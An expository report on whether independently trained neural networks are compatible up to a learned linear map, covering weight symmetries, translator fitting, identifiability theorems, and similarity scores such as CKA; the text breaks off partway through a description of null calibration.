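# Whether independently trained neural networks are compatible up to a learned linear map

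## What it means for two networks to be compatible up to a linear map

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, usually adds a constant to each result, and applies a simple nonlinear function. The resulting list is the layer's activation, or representation, of the input. A layer of width 4,096 has 4,096 units that each output one number, so its activation is a point in 4,096-dimensional space. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps until the outputs are good.

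Training does not fix what any one coordinate stands for, because it scores only the final output and the later layers adapt to however the earlier layers arrange their activations. Two networks of the same design, trained on the same data from different random starts, can be equally accurate and still produce quite different activations for the same photograph. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, illustrates this with five separately trained autoencoders, networks that encode an input and then reconstruct it from the encoding. The inputs were images of handwritten digits. When he projected each network's activations onto their own directions of greatest spread, the five plots showed the same clusters in almost the same layout. When he instead projected the other four networks' activations onto one network's directions, the plots no longer looked alike.

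In *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks*, Moschella (2024) joined the encoder of one autoencoder to the decoder of another that differed only in its random seed. Because of the mismatch, the average reconstruction error over four image datasets rose from 1.58 to about 100.

There has since been much research on whether a simple map can correct the mismatch. In this report, the sender is the network that supplies the activations, the receiver is the network that uses them, and a translator is any map learned to carry activations from the sender to the receiver. The most studied translator is a linear map, which multiplies the activations by a single matrix.

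### A network with two hidden units

The whole problem fits into a network with one input $x$, two hidden units and one output. The hidden weights are $(1,-1)$ and the output weights are also $(1,-1)$. The hidden units apply the ReLU function, which leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one by zero. The network therefore computes

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)=x.$$

One unit is active for positive inputs and the other for negative ones. For $x=3$ the activation is $(3,0)$ and the output is $3-0=3$. For $x=-2$ the activation is $(0,2)$ and the output is $0-2=-2$.

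Now swap the two units, along with the weights that enter and leave them. The copy has hidden weights $(-1,1)$ and output weights $(-1,1)$. It computes $-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, which is again $x$, but its activation for $x=3$ is $(0,3)$. Anyone who feeds the original's $(3,0)$ straight into the copy's output weights gets $-3$, and in general gets $-x$. A swap matrix puts this right:

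$$(a,\;b)\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}=(b,\;a).$$

It carries every activation of the original to the copy's activation with no error at all.

Averaging the weights goes badly. The mean of $1$ and $-1$ is $0$, so all four weights of the averaged network are $0$, and it outputs $0$ for every input. The two endpoints are perfect and differ only in the order of their units, yet the point halfway between them is useless. (In large networks, too, mismatched units are a main reason why averaging fails.)

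### Where the arbitrariness comes from

Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, is a weight symmetry, meaning a change to the weights that leaves the network's function the same. Reordering units works for any nonlinear function they apply. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that a layer of $d$ units has $d!$ equivalent orderings, which is over 3.6 million for ten units.

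*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) also describes a rescaling symmetry of ReLU units. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number $\alpha$ and its outgoing weights by $1/\alpha$ leaves the output unchanged. In the example, if we double the first hidden weight and halve the first output weight, the activation for $x=3$ becomes $(6,0)$ and the output is still 3. The translator from the original network to the rescaled one stretches one axis and leaves the other unchanged, so it cannot be a rotation.

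*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists wider symmetries. If no nonlinear function stands between two layers with weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, the second layer can undo any invertible matrix $g$ applied to the first layer's output, because $W_2g^{-1}gW_1=W_2W_1$. Transformers, the design behind most current language models, have the same freedom. A transformer scores how relevant one position in a text is to another by multiplying two projections of the activations, and an invertible matrix applied to one projection can be undone in the other.

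These symmetries explain why coordinates are arbitrary, but they do not show that two training runs produce networks that differ only by a symmetry. Networks that compute the same function can also have dissimilar activations. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) studied networks with one hidden layer and proved that the symmetries they catalogued affect activations only by adding, duplicating or scaling features. When spare units are available, two ReLU networks that compute exactly the same function can have nearly uncorrelated tables of inner products between activations. A rotation leaves every inner product unchanged, so no rotation can map one such network's activations onto the other's.

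The two-unit network shows how this can happen. Adding a third unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, with an output weight of $0$, leaves the output equal to $x$ but gives the activation an extra coordinate. If that unit's incoming weight and constant are then multiplied by a hundred, the extra coordinate dominates every length and angle for inputs well above 1. A linear map can still recover the original activation by dropping that coordinate.

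### How much freedom the translator has

So it matters a good deal which maps a translator may use. The usual classes run from strict to loose, and each contains the ones above it:

| Class of map | What it can do to the coordinates | Adjustable numbers at width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Nothing | 0 |
| Permutation | Reorder them | None continuous; 4,096! orderings |
| Rotation (orthogonal map) | Turn or reflect the space, preserving lengths and angles | About 8.4 million |
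| General linear map | Also stretch, shear or discard directions | About 16.8 million |
| Affine map | Also add a constant vector | 4,096 more |
| Nonlinear map | Bend the space | Depends on the design |

A linear map from width $d$ to width $d$ has $d^2$ free parameters. A rotation has $d(d-1)/2$, roughly half as many, because its columns must have unit length and be at right angles to one another.

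The claim that two networks are compatible is stronger when a more restricted class of maps is enough to connect them. If the class includes very powerful maps, the claim becomes nearly empty, because such a map could do the receiver's work by itself. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) checked for this by replacing the sender with an untrained, randomly initialised network and training the same kind of map. The error stayed high, especially when the untrained network replaced many layers, so the map was not simply learning the task.

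### Fitting a translator

The standard methods need paired activations, which come from showing the same inputs (anchors) to both networks. Put the sender's activations for $n$ anchors into the rows of a matrix $X$ and the receiver's into the rows of $Y$. Least squares looks for the matrix $W$ that minimises $\|XW-Y\|_F^2$, the sum of the squared errors over all entries. If the sender's activations span all of its dimensions, the answer is

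$$W=(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top Y.$$

Ridge regression adds a penalty $\lambda\|W\|_F^2$ on large entries, with $\lambda>0$, and gives

$$W_\lambda=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top Y,$$

which exists even when anchors are scarce. The Procrustes fit minimises the same squared error as least squares but allows only rotations. It takes the singular value decomposition $X^\top Y=U\Sigma V^\top$, which splits a matrix into two rotations and a stretch, and throws the stretch away:

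$$R=UV^\top.$$

To fit an affine map, one can subtract the mean activation on each side, fit the matrix, and then add back the receiver's mean. Procrustes also needs equal widths, so Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023) pad the narrower space with zeros in *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*.

In the two-unit example, the inputs $3$ and $-2$ are anchors enough. They give

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad Y=\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\2&0\end{pmatrix},$$

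and both least squares and Procrustes return the swap matrix exactly.

### Why only held-out inputs count

A linear fit is easier to misread in large networks, where the width can exceed the number of anchors. With a width of 4,096 and 1,000 anchors, each column of $W$ has 4,096 unknowns but only 1,000 equations. Unless the sender's activations on the anchors are linearly dependent, an exact solution exists for any $Y$. The error on the anchors would be zero whether $Y$ held the receiver's true activations, the same activations in shuffled order, or random numbers, so a perfect fit on fewer anchors than dimensions is not evidence that the networks are compatible.

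The problem shrinks slowly as the number of anchors grows. Even with 8,192 anchors, a least-squares fit to pure noise explains about half of the variance on those anchors (4,096 divided by 8,192).

A rotation is much less flexible, because it can match the anchors exactly only if all their inner products agree in the two spaces. But a small set of activations in a high-dimensional space may have similar lengths and lie nearly at right angles to one another. If that is true in both networks, a rotation will align the two sets fairly well however the inputs are paired. Fitting the translator on some inputs and scoring it on others solves this problem for every class of map.

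Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues found that a linear map's extra freedom can make it perform worse than a rotation. They used about as many anchors as dimensions, so plain least squares had barely enough equations to determine the map. The rotation beat the least-squares map on test data from all nine image and text classification datasets. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the classifiers scored 0.76 on the activations they were trained for, 0.71 on activations translated by the rotation, 0.62 on those translated by least squares, and 0.07 on untranslated ones. An affine map fitted by gradient descent did about as well as the rotation overall, though it has more freedom than either of the other maps. This suggests that the problem was the unrestrained fit rather than linear maps as such.

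Testing on held-out inputs from the same source as the anchors also doesn't show whether a translator works on other kinds of data. Moschella points out that the match between two spaces holds only in the region the data occupy. A translator fitted on photographs may not be useful for X-rays.

### Three meanings of "compatible"

The most literal sense of compatibility is recovery. A translator recovers the receiver's activations if it maps the sender's activations close to them on held-out inputs. Researchers often report recovery as the share of the variance in the receiver's activations that the translator explains.

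A different test of compatibility is whether the receiver's remaining layers can perform well on the translator's output. Bansal and colleagues measure this by stitching, which joins the lower layers of a frozen sender to the upper layers of a frozen receiver through a small translator. If $b(x)$ is the activation that the sender's lower layers produce from an input $x$, $T$ is the translator and $u$ is the receiver's upper layers, the joined network computes $u(T(b(x)))$. Its stitching penalty is the lowest loss it can reach with any translator in the permitted class, minus the loss of the intact receiver. In practice, they train $T$ on the task's training set and estimate the penalty on its test set. The translator doesn't have to reproduce the receiver's activations, as long as the receiver performs well on its output.

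Two networks are compatible under averaging if a network with the average of their weights works about as well as they do. Averaging uses the networks' weights instead of their activations, so they must have the same architecture. It involves no map between the networks unless someone first rearranges one network's weights.

Two networks can have some of these properties without the others. The swapped two-unit networks have perfect recovery and perfect use, but averaging them does not produce a working network. The network with the idle third unit has use without recovery. No linear or affine map can compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ from the original's two activations, because that function bends at $x=1$ and neither activation does. But the larger network ignores that coordinate, so a translator that fills it with zeros always gives the right output. Recovery is exact in the opposite direction,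 so compatibility can also depend on the direction of translation.

A translator can also recover most of the receiver's representation without producing something the receiver can use. Suppose the representation has two uncorrelated coordinates, one with 99% of the variance and the other with 1%, and the receiver's output depends only on the second. A translator that gets the first coordinate right and replaces the second with its mean explains 99% of the variance, but the receiver then gives the same answer to every input.

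### Four degrees of relatedness

Networks described as "independently trained" differ in how much they have in common at the start. The most closely related pairs start from the same checkpoint, a set of weights saved after some training, as when two companies each adapt the same public language model for their own purposes. Less closely related pairs share only their initial random weights and then train separately, for instance on the same data in a different order.

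Other pairs never share weights but have the same training data or the same tokenizer, the fixed procedure that splits text into the units a language model processes. A shared tokenizer makes anchors easy to pair because both models split a sentence at the same places. With different tokenizers, someone has to decide which positions in the two models correspond. The most distant pairs share neither weights, training data, nor a tokenizer.

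A shared checkpoint differs from a shared random start. In experiments by Frankle and colleagues that Maiorca summarises, larger networks needed some shared training before error stayed low along the straight line between their weights.

A good linear map between related networks is also weak evidence that independently trained networks are compatible. A network and a lightly retrained copy may be compatible through the identity map simply because the retraining barely changed the coordinates.

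The open question is then whether a rotation, or at most a linear or affine map, can translate between networks with no shared ancestry well enough for recovery or for use on held-out inputs. If such compatibility requires shared ancestry, translators between unrelated networks should fail no matter how many anchors are used to fit them. If shared ancestry only removes the need to learn a translator, a fitted map should work between unrelated networks, but the identity map should fail.

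## What theory proves about networks trained on the same task

For many common types of network, *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves that when two networks give every possible output the same probability on every input, an invertible matrix maps the last-layer activations of one exactly onto those of the other. This holds even if the networks started training from different weights. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine it uniquely. These activations are linearly identifiable because the output probabilities determine them up to an invertible matrix.

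### Which models the theorem covers

The theorem applies to models of the form

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y))}{\sum_{y'}\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y'))}.$$

Here $x$ is the input and $y$ is one of the possible outputs, or labels. The vector $f(x)$ is the network's last activation, with $M$ coordinates, and $g(y)$ is a vector of the same length for the label $y$. Their dot product is the label's score, or logit. The exponentials and the sum turn the scores into probabilities.

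In an image classifier, the labels are the classes and $g(y)$ is the set of final-layer weights for class $y$. In a next-token predictor such as GPT-2, $x$ is the text so far, the labels are the tokens in the vocabulary, and $g(y)$ is the output vector of token $y$. BERT, a language model that fills in hidden words, and contrastive image models, which learn to pick the true patch of an image from among wrong ones, also have this form. The proof does not depend on how a network computes $f(x)$, so the two networks can differ in depth and design if they have the same labels and $M$.

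### From equal probabilities to a matrix

Take two models, $(f,g)$ and $(f',g')$, with equal probabilities. Dividing the probability of label $a$ by that of label $b$ cancels the sum in the denominator, and taking the logarithm leaves the log-odds:

$$\log\frac{p(a\mid x)}{p(b\mid x)}=(g(a)-g(b))\cdot f(x).$$

Equal probabilities mean equal log-odds, so for every input and every pair of labels

$$(g(a)-g(b))\cdot f(x)=(g'(a)-g'(b))\cdot f'(x).$$

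Each such equation fixes one number about $f(x)$, and $M$ suitable equations fix all of it. Choose a reference label $y_0$ and $M$ others. Put the differences $g(y_i)-g(y_0)$ into the columns of a matrix $L$, and the second model's differences into $L'$. Then

$$L^\top f(x)=L'^\top f'(x).$$

If the $M$ difference vectors in $L$ are linearly independent, $L$ has an inverse, and

$$f(x)=A\,f'(x),\qquad A=(L^\top)^{-1}L'^\top.$$

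Activations are column vectors here, so the matrix multiplies them from the left. The same matrix $A$ works for every input $x$. It is invertible if the activations $f(x)$ span all $M$ dimensions, because the outputs of a singular matrix span fewer than $M$.

A model with two-dimensional activations and three labels shows the result in numbers. Let the first model's label vectors be $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the second model's be $(0,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Suppose that for some input both models give labels 2 and 3 log-odds of 4 and 3 against label 1. The first model's activation must be $(4,3)$. The second model's activation $(a,b)$ must satisfy $2a=4$ and $a+b=3$, so it is $(2,1)$. For this input and all others,

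$$f(x)=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}f'(x).$$

This matrix stretches and shears, so it isn't a rotation. The form of the model allows it because the label vectors can cancel any invertible matrix applied to the activations. The theorem therefore guarantees a linear map for the last layer, but not that this map is a rotation.

The formula for $A$ contains only label vectors, so in the ideal case, someone who had both models' output weights could compute $A$ without running any anchors through either network.

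### Enough labels to fix every direction

Roeder and colleagues call the requirement on the difference vectors the diversity condition. There must be more labels than activation coordinates ($K\geq M+1$ for $K$ classes and $M$ coordinates), and the label vectors must spread out in every direction. The smallest GPT-2 has far more labels than it needs, with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and 768 coordinates. Roeder and colleagues argue that the spread is also a mild assumption, since randomly chosen label vectors have it with probability one.

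Many image classifiers don't meet the condition. With ten classes, there are at most nine independent differences, so if the last activation has 512 coordinates, equal outputs fix at most nine directions and leave at least 503 free. Two such classifiers could agree on every probability and still have quite different activations in the free directions.

The theorem also covers models that add a constant to each label's score, because the constants can be included in $g(y)$ as an extra coordinate, matched by a coordinate of $f(x)$ that always equals 1. The map between the original activations may then be affine instead of linear.

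### How close training gets

These models are usually trained to minimize cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p$ for the correct label. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, show that under mild conditions a sufficiently flexible model has exactly one best output distribution. Two perfectly trained copies would therefore give the same probabilities, and the theorem would apply. Real training uses finite data and stops early, so Roeder and colleagues measured how close to linear the relation is in practice.

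They used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds directions in the two spaces along which the activations vary together. The mean canonical correlation is 1 if an invertible linear map connects the two sets of activations, and 0 if they are uncorrelated.

Their cleanest test was a simulation with points in a plane, 18 classes and two-dimensional activations. An already trained network supplied the labels, so two new networks of the same design could in principle match those labels exactly. After about 4,000 training steps, the mean correlation between the new networks had reached its maximum, and the best linear map made the relation between their activations nearly a straight line.

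They then trained contrastive models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, to match a patch from the top half of an image with one from the bottom half. Linear similarity increased during training, with more training data, and as they widened the hidden layers from 64 to 8,192 units. Across four released sizes of GPT-2, the last layers were more strongly correlated than three earlier layers.

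CCA is a lenient measure because it gives a direction with almost no variance the same weight as the most prominent one. Roeder and colleagues also computed it on training data. The trends are more persuasive than any single score, because more data and capacity should bring the networks' outputs closer to the optimum. The compared CIFAR-10 activations had 64 coordinates throughout, so the wider hidden layers did not give CCA more directions to fit.

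### Why nearly equal outputs are not enough

*Challenges in Explaining Representational Similarity Through Identifiability* points out that practical models rarely satisfy the assumption of exactly equal probabilities. Whether nearly equal probabilities give a nearly linear relation depends on how one measures "nearly".

Suppose two classifiers are almost certain that a photograph shows a cat. One gives "spaceship" a probability of one in a million and "chair" one in a billion, and the other swaps these two probabilities. The standard measure of the gap between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, which is also the extra cross-entropy from using the wrong distribution. Here it is about 0.000007, so training puts almost no pressure on the models to remove the disagreement. But the log-odds of "spaceship"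 against "chair" are $+6.9$ in one model and $-6.9$ in the other, and the proof requires log-odds to match for rare labels as much as for common ones.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, built pairs of models that exploit this. In two dimensions, one can picture the label vectors as points around a circle, with each class's activations clustered near the direction of its label vector. The second model has the same clusters in a different order around the circle, and each label vector moves with its cluster, so both models put every input in the same class. An invertible matrix can rotate, stretch or reflect the circle, but it can't change which clusters are neighbours.

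Lengthening the label vectors pushes nearly all the probability onto the top label, which the models agree on. When Nielsen and colleagues increased the length from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The activations did not change, and their mean canonical correlation never rose above 0.001. Two models can therefore both come arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss and still have activations that no linear map aligns.

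This proves that such pairs exist but doesn't show that training tends to find them. The evidence from trained networks is weaker. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with only two coordinates in the last activation. In one run the "truck" cluster lay between "automobile" and "ship", and in another it lay between "automobile" and "horse". The two runs had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18) but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. Their outputs were not close, however, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. The example shows that networks with nearly equal loss can differ, though two coordinates leave unusually little room for ten classes.

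The same researchers also trained small networks on simulated classification tasks, with 20 random seeds at each of five widths from 16 to 256. Wider networks had more similar activations, and their output distributions were closer under a measure that is sensitive to rare labels. Roeder and colleagues likewise found better linear agreement between higher-capacity networks on CIFAR-10.

### Distances that do give a guarantee

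The measure in those simulations compares log-probabilities, scaled by how much they vary, so rare labels count. Nielsen and colleagues proved that if two models are within $\epsilon$ of each other on this measure, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most $2M\epsilon$, where $M$ is the number of coordinates and dissimilarity runs from 0 (equivalent) to 1 (unrelated). With 768 coordinates, the bound is below 1 only if $\epsilon$ is below about 0.00065. Their CIFAR-10 models had only two coordinates but were still too far apart for the bound to apply.

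A simpler distance appears in Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*. They centre each model's logits so that they sum to zero, and take the average squared difference between the two models:

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2=\mathbb{E}_x\,\|u(x)-u'(x)\|^2,$$

where $u(x)$ and $u'(x)$ are the two lists of logits. A small logit distance guarantees a high mean canonical correlation, though the guarantee weakens if the logits vary very little in some direction.

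They also asked when a small KL divergence implies a small logit distance. If every probability in both models is at least $\tau$, then

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2\leq\frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,d_{\text{KL}}.$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the bound multiplies the KL divergence by at least 23 million. Even a KL divergence of 0.001 would only limit the squared logit distance to about 23,000. Nielsen and colleagues show that no proof could improve the dependence on $\tau$ by much.

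Nielsen and colleagues tested this difference in distillation, where a student network trains to copy a teacher's outputs, usually by minimising the KL divergence. On simulated data and on CIFAR-100, students trained to match the teacher's logits had activations more linearly similar to the teacher's than students trained the usual way did. On another image dataset, the logit-trained students also better preserved attributes that a linear classifier could read from the teacher's activations. The loss function therefore affects linear compatibility even when one network trains directly on another's outputs.

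### Layers below the last one

The proof by Roeder and colleagues applies only to the last activation because it relies on a dot product between that activation and the output. Earlier activations pass through further nonlinear layers, so networks that compute the same function can have very different activations, as Theiss and colleagues showed for networks with one hidden layer. A theorem about earlier layers therefore needs an extra assumption.

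Nelson and colleagues assume that the layers above the activation nearly preserve distances. Call the network up to the chosen layer the encoder $f$ and the rest the decoder $g$. For nearby activations $z$ and $z'$, they require

$$\frac{1}{1+L}\|z-z'\|\leq\|g(z)-g(z')\|\leq(1+L)\|z-z'\|.$$

If $L=0$, the decoder preserves small distances exactly. The idle third unit in the earlier example violates the lower limit, because two activations that differ only in that unit give the same decoder output.

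Now suppose two trained networks have the same outputs. One can pass from the first network's activations to the shared outputs through $g$, and then back to the second network's activations through the inverse of $g'$. Neither step distorts distances much, so the combined map doesn't either. A known result in geometry places any such map close to one that preserves distances exactly, and those maps are all rigid, meaning a rotation or reflection plus a shift. Under some further conditions on smoothness and on the shape of the activation space, Nelson and colleagues conclude that some rigid map $h$ satisfies

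$$\|f(x)-h(f'(x))\|\leq c_D\sqrt{2L+L^2}\,\Delta$$

for almost every input. Here $\Delta$ is the diameter of the activation space and $c_D$ depends only on its dimension $D$. They call this near-identifiability, since the activations agree up to a simple map and a bounded error.

The predicted map differs between kinds of model. An autoencoder has to reproduce its input in fixed coordinates, such as pixel values. If one encoder stretched its activations, its decoder would have to shrink them again, which the limit on distortion rules out. The decoder can undo a rotation without distortion, so two autoencoders can still differ by a rotation. In a GPT-class model, the label vectors can compensate for any stretch of the last activation, so two such models need to agree only up to a linear map.

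Nelson and colleagues extend the rigid result to supervised classifiers and to the middle layers of language models, but the argument is weaker there. They treat the last activation as the network's output, and independent networks agree on that activation only up to a linear map, which may stretch distances. One could use the logits instead, since networks that give equal probabilities have the same centred logits, but then every layer up to the logits would have to preserve distances. That is a strong assumption for a classifier, which is trained to give similar outputs for different photographs of the same class.

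The bound is also very loose. In three dimensions $c_D$ is about 18.8, so even if a decoder distorts distances by only 1%, the bound allows an error of 2.7 times the diameter of the whole space. For now, the theorem gives a reason to expect rigid agreement, but not a useful estimate of the error.

A small experiment supports the trend. Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of autoencoders on handwritten digits and varied how nonlinear their layers were, which controls the decoder's distortion. As the distortion fell, the error left by the best rigid map between each pair fell towards zero. But the autoencoders with the least distortion also reconstructed the digits worst, and at the extreme setting they were entirely linear.

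They then aligned pairs of existing models that had trained independently on the same data. These were two copies of Pythia-160M (an open language model), two pairs of masked autoencoders (which reconstruct images from partly hidden versions), and two ResNet-18 image classifiers. One of the masked-autoencoder pairs combined models of different sizes. The table gives the average error after alignment as a fraction of the diameter of the activation space:

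| Pair | Permutation | Rigid | Linear | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Masked autoencoders, pair 1 | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 |
| Masked autoencoders, pair 2 | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 |

The permutations may also flip signs, and the rigid maps include a single scaling factor. Independent component analysis (ICA) searches each space separately for the axes along which the activations are most statistically independent. If a linear map connects two spaces, ICA should find the same axes in both, except for their order and signs. ICA achieved 25% to 59% of the improvement that a fitted rigid map made over a permutation.

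These results don't match the theory well, though Nelson and colleagues take them as support for it. If language models needed a general linear map and autoencoders only a rigid one, the extra freedom of the linear map should help Pythia most. But it reduced Pythia's error by only 13%, against 67% and 54% for the masked autoencoders. Nelson and colleagues also fitted and scored every map on the same data, which favours the more flexible maps, and their table has no shuffled pairs for comparison. The table does show that reordering units is not enough, and that a rotation alone removes a good part of the mismatch in all four pairs.

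### Networks that share a task but no weights

Suppose two language models share a tokenizer, width and training text but start from unrelated random weights. If both get close to the best possible output distribution, and their logits agree even for unlikely tokens, a single matrix $A$ should map one model's final-layer activations to the other's. The identity map should fail, because the training objective doesn't favour any particular $A$. This would be expected if shared ancestry only removes the need to learn a translator. In the middle layers, a rigid or linear translator is a reasonable guess, but it depends on an assumption about distances that is hard to check in large networks.

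The derivation fails at its first step if the two models use different tokenizers. One model may assign a probability to "understanding" as a single token, while the other assigns one to "under" and then another to "standing". Even if both models give every whole text the same probability, they have no common list of next-token log-odds to equate.

The theorem may also not apply to models trained on different data, because their best output distributions can match only where the data agree on what follows a given input. For example, a model trained on medical notes and one trained on court rulings may continue the same sentence quite differently. The theorem doesn't connect a classifier to an autoencoder either, since their outputs aren't comparable. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, say that the apparent convergence of representations across different methods still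 lacks a precise theoretical explanation. Nelson and colleagues say this gap exists because current proofs need different assumptions about the data for different kinds of model.

One possible explanation is that networks with different objectives recover the same underlying causes of the data, such as the position and size of an object in a picture. Nelson and colleagues call this structural identifiability, to distinguish it from statistical identifiability, which requires only that separate runs agree. They prove that a version of it holds for autoencoders that reconstruct their inputs perfectly, provided the causes are statistically independent, don't follow a bell curve, and produce the data through a map that nearly preserves distances. On four image datasets with known causes, applying independent component analysis (ICA) to an ordinary autoencoder raised the average score for keeping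 the causes in separate coordinates from 0.39 to 0.65. It is much less clear what the independent causes of ordinary text would be.

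## What similarity scores between trained networks show

The theorems leave out many pairs of networks whose outputs have nothing in common, such as an image classifier and a language model. Researchers have relied heavily on similarity scores for these pairs. A similarity score compares two networks' activations on paired inputs and gives one number, usually between 0 and 1. It doesn't provide a map between the two sets of activations, so what a high or low score implies about a linear map depends on how the score is calculated.

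### Centered kernel alignment

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) for comparing networks. Put the two networks' activations for $n$ inputs into the rows of $X$ and $Y$, and subtract the mean of each column. The table $K=XX^\top$ then holds the inner product of every pair of inputs in the first network, and $L=YY^\top$ holds the same for the second. Both tables are $n\times n$, so the networks can have different widths. The score is

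$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\|K\|_F\,\|L\|_F}=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes centred kernel alignment (CKA) as the cosine of the angle between the two networks' tables of inner products. A CKA of 1 means that one table is a multiple of the other. Because inner products determine a set of vectors up to a rotation, a rotation and a single scaling factor then map one network's centred activations exactly onto the other's. This is stronger than linear compatibility, but it holds only for the inputs in the tables.

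Stretching the space lowers CKA even though a linear map can undo the stretch. Suppose one network's activations have 100 uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance, and the other network's are identical except that one coordinate is 100 times larger. Dividing that coordinate by 100 recovers the first network's activations perfectly, but

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{100^2+99}{\sqrt{100}\,\sqrt{100^4+99}}\approx 0.10.$$

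Kornblith and colleagues chose this behaviour deliberately. They proved that if the activations have as many independent dimensions as there are inputs, any score that is unchanged by all invertible linear maps gives every such network the same value. Fitting a translator on too few anchors runs into the same problem. They also argued that scale matters in a network because gradient descent learns fastest along high-variance directions. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adds the example of batch normalization, a common rescaling step that amounts to an invertible linear map but changes how a network behaves.

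Kornblith and colleagues used CKA to match the corresponding layers of networks that started from different random weights, which earlier scores had failed to do. Wider networks were more similar to each other. Networks trained on different datasets had similar early layers but not similar later ones.

Two networks can also have a CKA just below 1 and still differ in a way that matters to the receiver. In the earlier example, one coordinate has 99% of the variance and the receiver uses only the other. If two networks agree on the first coordinate but have unrelated values for the second, their CKA is still 0.9999.

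### Nearest neighbours in common

The mutual nearest-neighbour score uses only the question of which inputs lie close together. For each input $i$, find its $k$ nearest neighbours in each space, $N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$, and average the share that the two sets have in common:

$$\mathrm{mKNN}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}.$$

A perfect score doesn't imply that any linear map exists. Nielsen and colleagues built classifiers with the same clusters in different orders around a circle. If the clusters are tight and each has more than $k$ points, every point keeps its neighbours, so the score is 1, but no linear map turns one order into the other.

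A low score doesn't rule out a linear map either. In the example with 100 coordinates, stretching one of them a hundredfold would change most of each input's nearest neighbours, but a linear map would still convert one space exactly into the other.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In the best-known claim based on these scores, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of data, are converging to "a shared statistical model of reality". They treat an image and its caption as two projections of the same events. They argue that fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so larger and more general networks should have more similar representations.

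"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, objective and training data. It grouped the models by how many tasks from a standard benchmark each could solve, then measured neighbour overlap within each group on photographs of places. Models in the groups that solved more tasks had representations more similar to each other.

They then compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models images from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The score measured how well an image's neighbours matched its caption's neighbours. Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Language models that agreed more with a strong vision model also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. CLIP, a family of vision models trained on captioned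 images, agreed with language models more than the other vision models did, but that agreement fell after further training on image classification.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that some information exists in only one kind of data, which may limit how far representations can converge. For example, touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour. Their hypothesis also concerns similarities between inputs, so even if it is true, a linear map may not convert one network's activations into another's with little error.

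### How width and depth inflate the scores

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that much of the apparent convergence came from the size of the models. CKA is above zero even for unrelated activations. If both networks produce independent random vectors of width $d$, with equal variance in every direction, the expected squared size of their sample cross-covariance is $d^2/(n-1)$. Dividing by the corresponding terms for each network gives a CKA of roughly

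$$\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

With 1,024 inputs, this is about 0.43 at width 768 and 0.80 at width 4,096. Real activations usually have most of their variance in fewer directions, which makes the effect smaller, but it still grows with width. This again happens because a few points in a very wide space lie nearly at right angles to each other, so any two tables of inner products look alike. The effect also occurs when the representations are truly similar. Gröger and colleagues constructed pairs whose true CKA could be any value below 1, and proved that the measured CKA approaches 1 as width grows with the number of inputs fixed.

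The number of layers introduces a second bias. Researchers often don't know which layers correspond, so they compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so their highest score tends to be higher by chance. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while two 40-layer models have 1,600.

Their correction, null calibration, measures what chance would produce. It works as follows:

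1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the maximum.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, so that images no longer match their captions, and use the same shuffle for all its layers.
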